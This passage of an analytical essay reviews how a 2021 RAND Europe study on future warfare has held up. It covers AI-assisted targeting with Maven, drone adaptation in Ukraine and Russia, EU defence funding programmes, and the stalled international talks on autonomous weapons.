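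Software that saves analysts from collecting data could let them spend longer judging each target, depending on how the army uses the saved time. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of about 20 people from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. If Cukor's 3% applied to the older cell, its staff did as much analysis as 60 people working on it full-time. Twenty full-time analysts would do a third as much. This calculation is rough because the numbers come from different settings, but it suggests that the army used at least some of the saved time to cut staff.

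The totals from Iran don't show how long people spent reviewing each target either. Twenty people dividing the first day's 1,000 targets among themselves and working 24 hours without a break would have had almost half an hour for each, and 200 people would have had almost five hours. The United States has not published how many people reviewed the targets or how long they took.

To be in control, a reviewer needs time, a source of information separate from the machine's data, and the freedom to refuse. An officer checking the Minab site against the outdated map could have studied it all day and still approved it. The most useful number would be the share of proposals reviewers reject, compared with the share that later turn out to be wrong. If the system is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers reject 1% of its proposals, they miss at least nine in ten of its mistakes.

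Some in the armed forces accept much of this. US Army War College Press' *Fighting with Data* (2026) argues that these systems move part of the thinking from people to machines, as well as speeding up existing procedures. Its publisher's foreword calls for designs that "preserve responsibility" and "expose uncertainty". A yellow box that doesn't show how sure the software is would not meet that standard.

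### How expectations have moved since 2021

In 2023, the European Defence Agency listed situational awareness in near real time among the trends that would shape defence beyond 2040, although Ukraine was already using Delta, a system that provides it.

RAND's own thinking has become more specific. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) examines whether AI will favour large forces or sophisticated ones, armies that hide or armies that search for them, central or local command, and attackers or defenders in cyberspace. It recommends that the US military use AI to exploit mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience.

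The case for mass is based on Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the First World War in which a force's strength is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. ScienceBlog gives the example of 300 advanced robotic jets, each nine times as lethal as its opponents, against 950 cheap drones. The jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500. The drones win with about 300 left. But the law assumes that all the aircraft can find and shoot at the enemy, so it may not hold against an army that hides well.

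The RAND team thinks hiding will remain possible. It imagines "fog of war machines", software that would time troop movements to gaps in satellite coverage, generate fake radio traffic and reveal some real forces to add to the confusion. The better argument for this view is that even a superintelligent system can't analyse information it doesn't have. Another is that fusing data from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning no known method can solve every large case quickly, but this isn't very convincing by itself because armies can often manage with approximate answers.

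Missing information is also why the study expects mission command to survive, with senior leaders setting the objectives and local units deciding how to achieve them. Even if AI made headquarters much cleverer, the unit at the front would still know things that headquarters did not. In cyber defence, AI could help programmers write code with fewer flaws, but hackers would also target the AI systems themselves.

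The UK Ministry of Defence's *Future Operating Environments 2040* (March 2026) goes further on speed and human control. The ministry tested its expectations against five possible future worlds and called whatever appeared in all of them a "good bet". One good bet is that AI will increasingly become a core part of military decision-making. The ministry expects decision cycles to shorten from minutes to seconds. If AI verifiably outperforms people, the human role could shrink from approving each action to supervising, then to only starting the process, and in some circumstances could disappear. The National Intelligence Council had raised a similar possibility in 2021, but mainly for countries that might not care about keeping humans in the loop.

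The British publication, which is not official policy, also covers several risks missing from Pataki's summary. Enemies could poison an AI system's data so that it flags false threats, and commanders could react too early. Companies could withdraw a service or attach conditions to it. The ministry's list of low-probability events includes states respecting existing international law and agreeing on norms for new technology.

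The British and RAND forecasts differ most on concealment. The ministry expects the battlefield to become increasingly transparent, as the council did in 2021, while the RAND team thinks deception could keep pace with sensors. They could both be partly right, since the ministry also expects armies to achieve surprise by deceiving sensors and exploiting automated decisions.

### The four tests for AI and data

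On direction the study does well, as almost any forecast that named AI and data would have.

The dates forecast in the wider literature were again too late, but by less than for drones. Cantafio Apitz and Marijan expected most military uses of AI, including the analysis of combined sensor data for advanced decision-making, to mature between 2030 and 2035. The United States was using Maven for this analysis in a major war by early 2026. The smaller error fits Kott and Perconti's finding that forecasters do better on information technology than on physical machines.

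RAND Europe's judgement about the importance of data has held up best. Cukor and Stanley both describe Maven's benefit largely as bringing data together, which is close to the study's claim that data makes the other technologies possible. Adaptation has also been slow, as RAND Europe expected. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, and in April 2025 the US Government Accountability Office was still finding duplicated work and restrictive data rules in the wider effort to connect American forces. *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a 2026 RAND chapter, lists access to talent and computing power alongside data as sources of military strength.

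The omissions are more serious. Pataki's summary does not mention that AI could pick the wrong target, or that people might have too little time to notice. Neither Pataki nor the National Intelligence Council mentioned language models, although OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020. By the end of 2024, the US military had connected a language model to its main targeting system.

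## What did the study advise, and how has the advice fared?

RAND Europe offered EU institutions and member states three sets of policy options. Pataki gives the direction of each set and the reasoning for it. The details are in an options brief that STOA published with the study.

### The three sets of options

One set of recommendations calls for continued investment in a broad range of capabilities, because new technology may make existing equipment obsolete and create a need for new skills and systems. It also recommends initiatives to keep the EU's societies, institutions and alliances cohesive in the face of sub-threshold activity, which the team expected to become more varied. The advice is for both EU and national institutions, but national governments own the armed forces and decide what to buy. Parliament can vote on EU programmes and budgets, but not on national military purchases.

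The study also recommends more agile rules and organisations, and more absorption capacity, the ability of an armed force or institution to adopt a new technology and use it well. An army that buys 10,000 drones but has no pilots, repair workshops or radio frequencies for them has little absorption capacity. Most of this work falls to national armed forces and defence ministries. Parliament can question officials in committee and amend EU laws on matters such as procurement, but it can't change how national forces train.

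The remaining recommendations are about investing in research and innovation by working more closely with industry. The EU has its own money to spend on this. This is also the area where Parliament has the most power, because it decides on the EU's defence research programmes jointly with the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

Pataki adds that EU countries may differ in their access to technology, what they can afford and how they think about strategy. The same advice could therefore produce quite different results in Poland and Ireland, which is one reason the team wanted countries to coordinate.

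### Does adaptation matter more than technology?

The advice on agility depends on the claim that technology alone is unlikely to transform the battlefield. Almost no war could refute that claim, so a more useful test is to compare armies with similar technology but different organisation and see how much organisation matters.

Russia and Ukraine come fairly close to this. Both built their small-drone forces from the same Chinese consumer quadcopters and parts, and Ukraine, the poorer country, kept up largely by changing how it buys weapons. Under one government scheme, drone units upload videos of their strikes, and officials check the footage and award points, such as 40 for a destroyed tank. Units then exchange their points for equipment in an online shop, Brave1 Market, where many manufacturers list their products. Successful units get more drones, and manufacturers find out quickly which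 models soldiers want. The government can also influence which targets units choose by changing the point values, and in 2025 it raised the reward for hitting infantry. An obvious weakness is that the units that most need drones may have the fewest points.

Soldiers also deal directly with equipment makers. CSIS's *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield* describes soldiers finding new uses for old equipment and asking for new technology as problems emerge. Many Ukrainian units have their own workshops, where technicians can change a drone's radio frequency or software without waiting for a new contract.

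Some of Russia's best results came from reorganisation too. In August 2024 its defence ministry founded Rubicon, a centre that develops drones, trains crews and sends its own units to the front. These units hunted Ukrainian supply vehicles and drone pilots, and analysts give them much of the credit for driving Ukraine out of Russia's Kursk region in early 2025. Their drones were similar to those of other Russian units.

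In February 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that a team of about ten Ukrainians playing the enemy had "destroyed" 17 armoured vehicles in half a day during the exercise Hedgehog 2025 in Estonia. The NATO troops had left tents and vehicles in plain view, though they could have hidden them without any new technology.

The 2026 HCSS paper, by Tim Sweijs, Jan Feldhusen, Markus Iven and Björn de Heer, reaches a similar conclusion. It examines which tactical developments in Ukraine will matter to NATO armies over the next three to five years, and counts leadership, training and organisational learning among the critical factors. It recommends more experimentation and faster feedback. But at least half of its main recommendations are for equipment, including reconnaissance drones, precision munitions and layered air defences, so it does not support reorganising instead of buying equipment.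 RAND also argues that Ukraine's advances need a policy framework suited to the country, but this is weaker support because RAND Europe also wrote the 2021 study.

The opposing view is that cheap drones changed the battlefield however armies were organised. A CSIS report reposted on The Republic of Agora traces drones back to the Kettering Bug, an American flying bomb of the First World War, and dates their first major use to Lebanon in 1982. For most of that time they played a minor role. The report argues that in Ukraine there was "a change in quantity that became a change in quality". Russia and Ukraine run their armies very differently, yet neither can safely drive near the front.

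Sudan may be a better example, because the forces fighting there are not known for institutional agility. Drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan this year, according to UN figures in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). The figure doesn't measure military success, but it does show how much a cheap weapon can change a war without much reform.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than RAND Europe's. Cheap drones changed the conditions for every army within their range, and organisation then strongly influenced which units coped. The evidence supports the advice on agility better than the conclusion behind it, because when an enemy can buy the same parts, a government has more control over how fast its own forces learn than over which technologies they face.

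### What the EU has done since

EU policy has moved in the direction of all three sets of options.

| Date | Measure | Money | Closest options |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Hub for EU Defence Innovation | No large fund of its own | Agility |
| November 2023 | New EU capability priorities | None attached | Capabilities |
| March 2025 | White Paper on defence readiness | Plan to raise up to €800 billion | Capabilities |
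| May 2025 | SAFE loans for joint purchases | Up to €150 billion of the €800 billion | Capabilities |
| November 2025 | Defence Industry Transformation Roadmap | Proposed fund of up to €1 billion for growing companies | Investment |
| October 2026 | AGILE programme for smaller companies | €115 million | Investment |

This resemblance doesn't show that the study influenced anyone, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine would have pushed the EU the same way. The European Parliament's *EU defence innovation* (2026) presents AGILE as a response to that war. The study did have readers elsewhere, since Cantafio Apitz and Marijan cite it in their synthesis for Project Ploughshares.

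EU defence planners' main reference on capabilities is the Capability Development Plan. Some of the priorities ministers drew from it in 2023 are based on the European Defence Agency's *Enhancing EU military capabilities beyond 2040*, a long-term assessment from the same year. The assessment puts more weight on technology than RAND Europe did. In the foreword, the agency's chief executive, Jiří Šedivý, calls maintaining technological supremacy through innovation a strategic necessity. But the agency also listed the adaptability of armed forces as a key trend, by which it meant fitting new technology to the old platforms that forces will still own.

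The White Paper names a broad range of seven priority areas, from air defence and ammunition to drones, AI and military transport. That breadth shows the weakness of this piece of advice, which is compatible with buying almost anything and so gives little help to a minister who can't afford all seven.

Parliament had little say over the largest sum. The Council adopted the SAFE loans under an emergency procedure that needs no vote in Parliament, and Parliament challenged this at the EU's Court of Justice in August 2025. Most of the rest of the €800 billion is national borrowing that the EU's budget rules would normally restrict.

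More modest action has followed the study's advice on cohesion. In November 2025 the Commission presented the European Democracy Shield, a package of measures against disinformation and foreign interference.

Agility has improved least. The European Defence Agency's innovation hub, which brings governments, researchers and companies together, held its first field trials in Italy in 2025, three years after defence ministers set it up. The trials tested autonomous delivery vehicles. In June 2025 the Commission proposed that authorities decide on permits for defence projects within 60 days. The European Policy Centre's *Dual-use innovation* describes an "impasse" in the EU's work on technology with both civilian and military uses, and argues that ending it will take changes to regulation and governance as well as more spending. RAND Europe's point about absorption capacity is similar.

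When the study came out, the EU already had a large investment programme, the European Defence Fund. It began in 2021 with almost €8 billion for the years to 2027, mostly for joint projects by companies and research centres from several countries. Such projects take years to organise and suit large contractors better than a start-up with a working prototype.

AGILE comes closest to what RAND Europe recommended. It gives grants to small and medium-sized companies working on new defence products, including those adapting civilian technology, and offers them access to testing and certification. Member states help choose the problems to work on. Parliament approved it by 536 votes to 101, with 16 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs approve €115m defence fund to fast-track tech from lab to battlefield* (2026). The Council of the EU announced the final adoption on 12 October in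 *Programme for agile and rapid defence innovation* (2026).

AGILE's timetable is fast by EU standards. Şeker (2026) reports in *AB, savunma inovasyonunu 115 milyon avroluk programla destekleyecek* that officials aim to award grants within four months and get products to armed forces within one to three years, with a first call for proposals in early 2027. If the one to three years start with the grant, the first products would reach soldiers between mid-2028 and mid-2030. A Ukrainian drone maker may go through many designs in that time. AGILE's budget is also less than 1.5% of the European Defence Fund's initial budget, so the programme is better seen as a trial of a faster method than as a change in how Europe equips its armies.

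### Autonomous weapons and the law

The word "regulatory" in RAND Europe's options refers, in Pataki's summary, to an environment that helps institutions benefit from new technology and limit the vulnerabilities that come with it. The summary contains no advice on whether to ban or restrict autonomous weapons.

Parliament first called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in 2014, in a resolution on armed drones, according to *European Parliament's New Guidelines on Military and Non-Military use of AI*. It repeated the call on 20 January 2021, six months before the study appeared. The 2021 vote was 364 to 274 with 52 abstentions, or 53% in favour, though Tigner calls the adoption "overwhelming" in *New European Parliament report calls for hemming in use of military AI*.

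The 2021 resolution, which is not binding, leaves room for some autonomous weapons. European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence*, an official summary, reports a call to ban weapons that can attack without meaningful human control, but also reports that autonomous weapons should be a last resort and are lawful only under strict human control. These positions are consistent if the ban covers weapons that choose their own targets and the conditions apply to other autonomous weapons. A drone with terminal guidance would probably be allowed, since a person picks the target.

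The European Defence Fund's legally binding regulation, adopted in April 2021, excludes funding for lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over decisions to select and engage targets in strikes against humans. A parliamentary amendment of September 2020, listed on the website Parltrack, had already welcomed the exclusion. The rule exempts early-warning systems and defensive countermeasures. It also applies only to the fund's own money, so a member state can still develop an excluded weapon with its national budget.

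The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, does not fill this gap, because it exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells image-recognition software to farmers and armies may have to follow the Act only for the version it sells to farmers. EU governments have defended this exemption because the treaties leave national security to them.

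That leaves international law, where talks have gone on for more than a decade. The latest round, a week-long conference in Geneva on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, ended on 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium and Ireland, all EU members, were among seven countries that had proposed negotiating rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The convention's 128 parties work by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

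*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft changed on the final night. A clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. At around two in the morning, the draft still called for states to negotiate an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had gone. Løvold's newsletter belongs to a group that campaigns for a treaty, but NPR gives a similar account of the result, which is two years to suggest rules that may be binding or optional. The United States had wanted five years of talks on voluntary guidelines.

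Supporters of a treaty could try the UN General Assembly instead, where no country has a veto. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* suggests they have enough votes. But a treaty would not bind the main military powers if they refused to join it.

### Do such studies feed an arms race?

Anti-militarist critics think the EU should put its effort into regulation and none into military technology. Marischka's *Artificial Intelligence in European Defence*, a critique of EU defence policy as a whole, makes this argument most fully. It was published on 15 January 2021, before the STOA study, so it does not respond to that study. According to Agence Europe's *Report by The Left on impact and threats of artificial intelligence* (2021), left-wing members of the Subcommittee on Security and Defence commissioned Marischka's work, and the same subcommittee requested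 the STOA study from RAND Europe.

Marischka argues that industry and investors promote military AI to attract public money, and that the EU's pursuit of "digital sovereignty" assumes a latent state of war between great powers. Countries that depend on each other's technology have a reason to avoid fighting, which a bloc loses if it makes everything itself. Özlem Alev Demirel, a member of Parliament, adds in the introduction that the arms build-up makes escalation more likely.

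Demirel also criticises an earlier RAND Europe study for treating national and international rules mainly as obstacles to technology. The European Defence Agency published that study's findings in *Exploring Europe's capability requirements for 2035 and beyond*, by Kepe, Black and colleagues. James Black also worked on the STOA study, so the criticism is indirectly relevant to it, though Demirel was not writing about it.

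Marischka was more specific about autonomy than Pataki's summary is. EU governments were promising that a person would confirm every use of force, but Marischka wrote that their armies were working on concepts in which people approve an area and a period of time, and machines find and attack targets within them. Today's dispute over whether a commander who orders a launch has chosen the target involves almost exactly the same ambiguity.

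The usual reply is that Europe has to prepare for what its adversaries adopt. RAND Europe made a version of this argument, as it expected European forces' use of technology to depend partly on adversaries' choices. *Innovative*, a briefing from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), goes further and argues that Europe can lead responsibly in military innovation only by "staying ahead of the curve".

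Events since 2021 support the reply on one point, that restraint by Europe alone would probably not have slowed Russia's work on autonomous weapons. Russia invaded Ukraine when the EU's defence programmes were still small, and in Geneva it refused even to negotiate while several European governments were asking for rules. This is a reason not to disarm unilaterally, but it doesn't weaken the case for regulation. A person chose the target for most of the drones that changed the war in Ukraine, so Europe could buy such drones in large numbers and still keep the limits that Parliament asked for.

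The critics have a stronger case about how arms races work. In his summary, Pataki treats adversaries' adoption of technology as something Europe must respond to, but does not consider that adversaries will respond to Europe in the same way.
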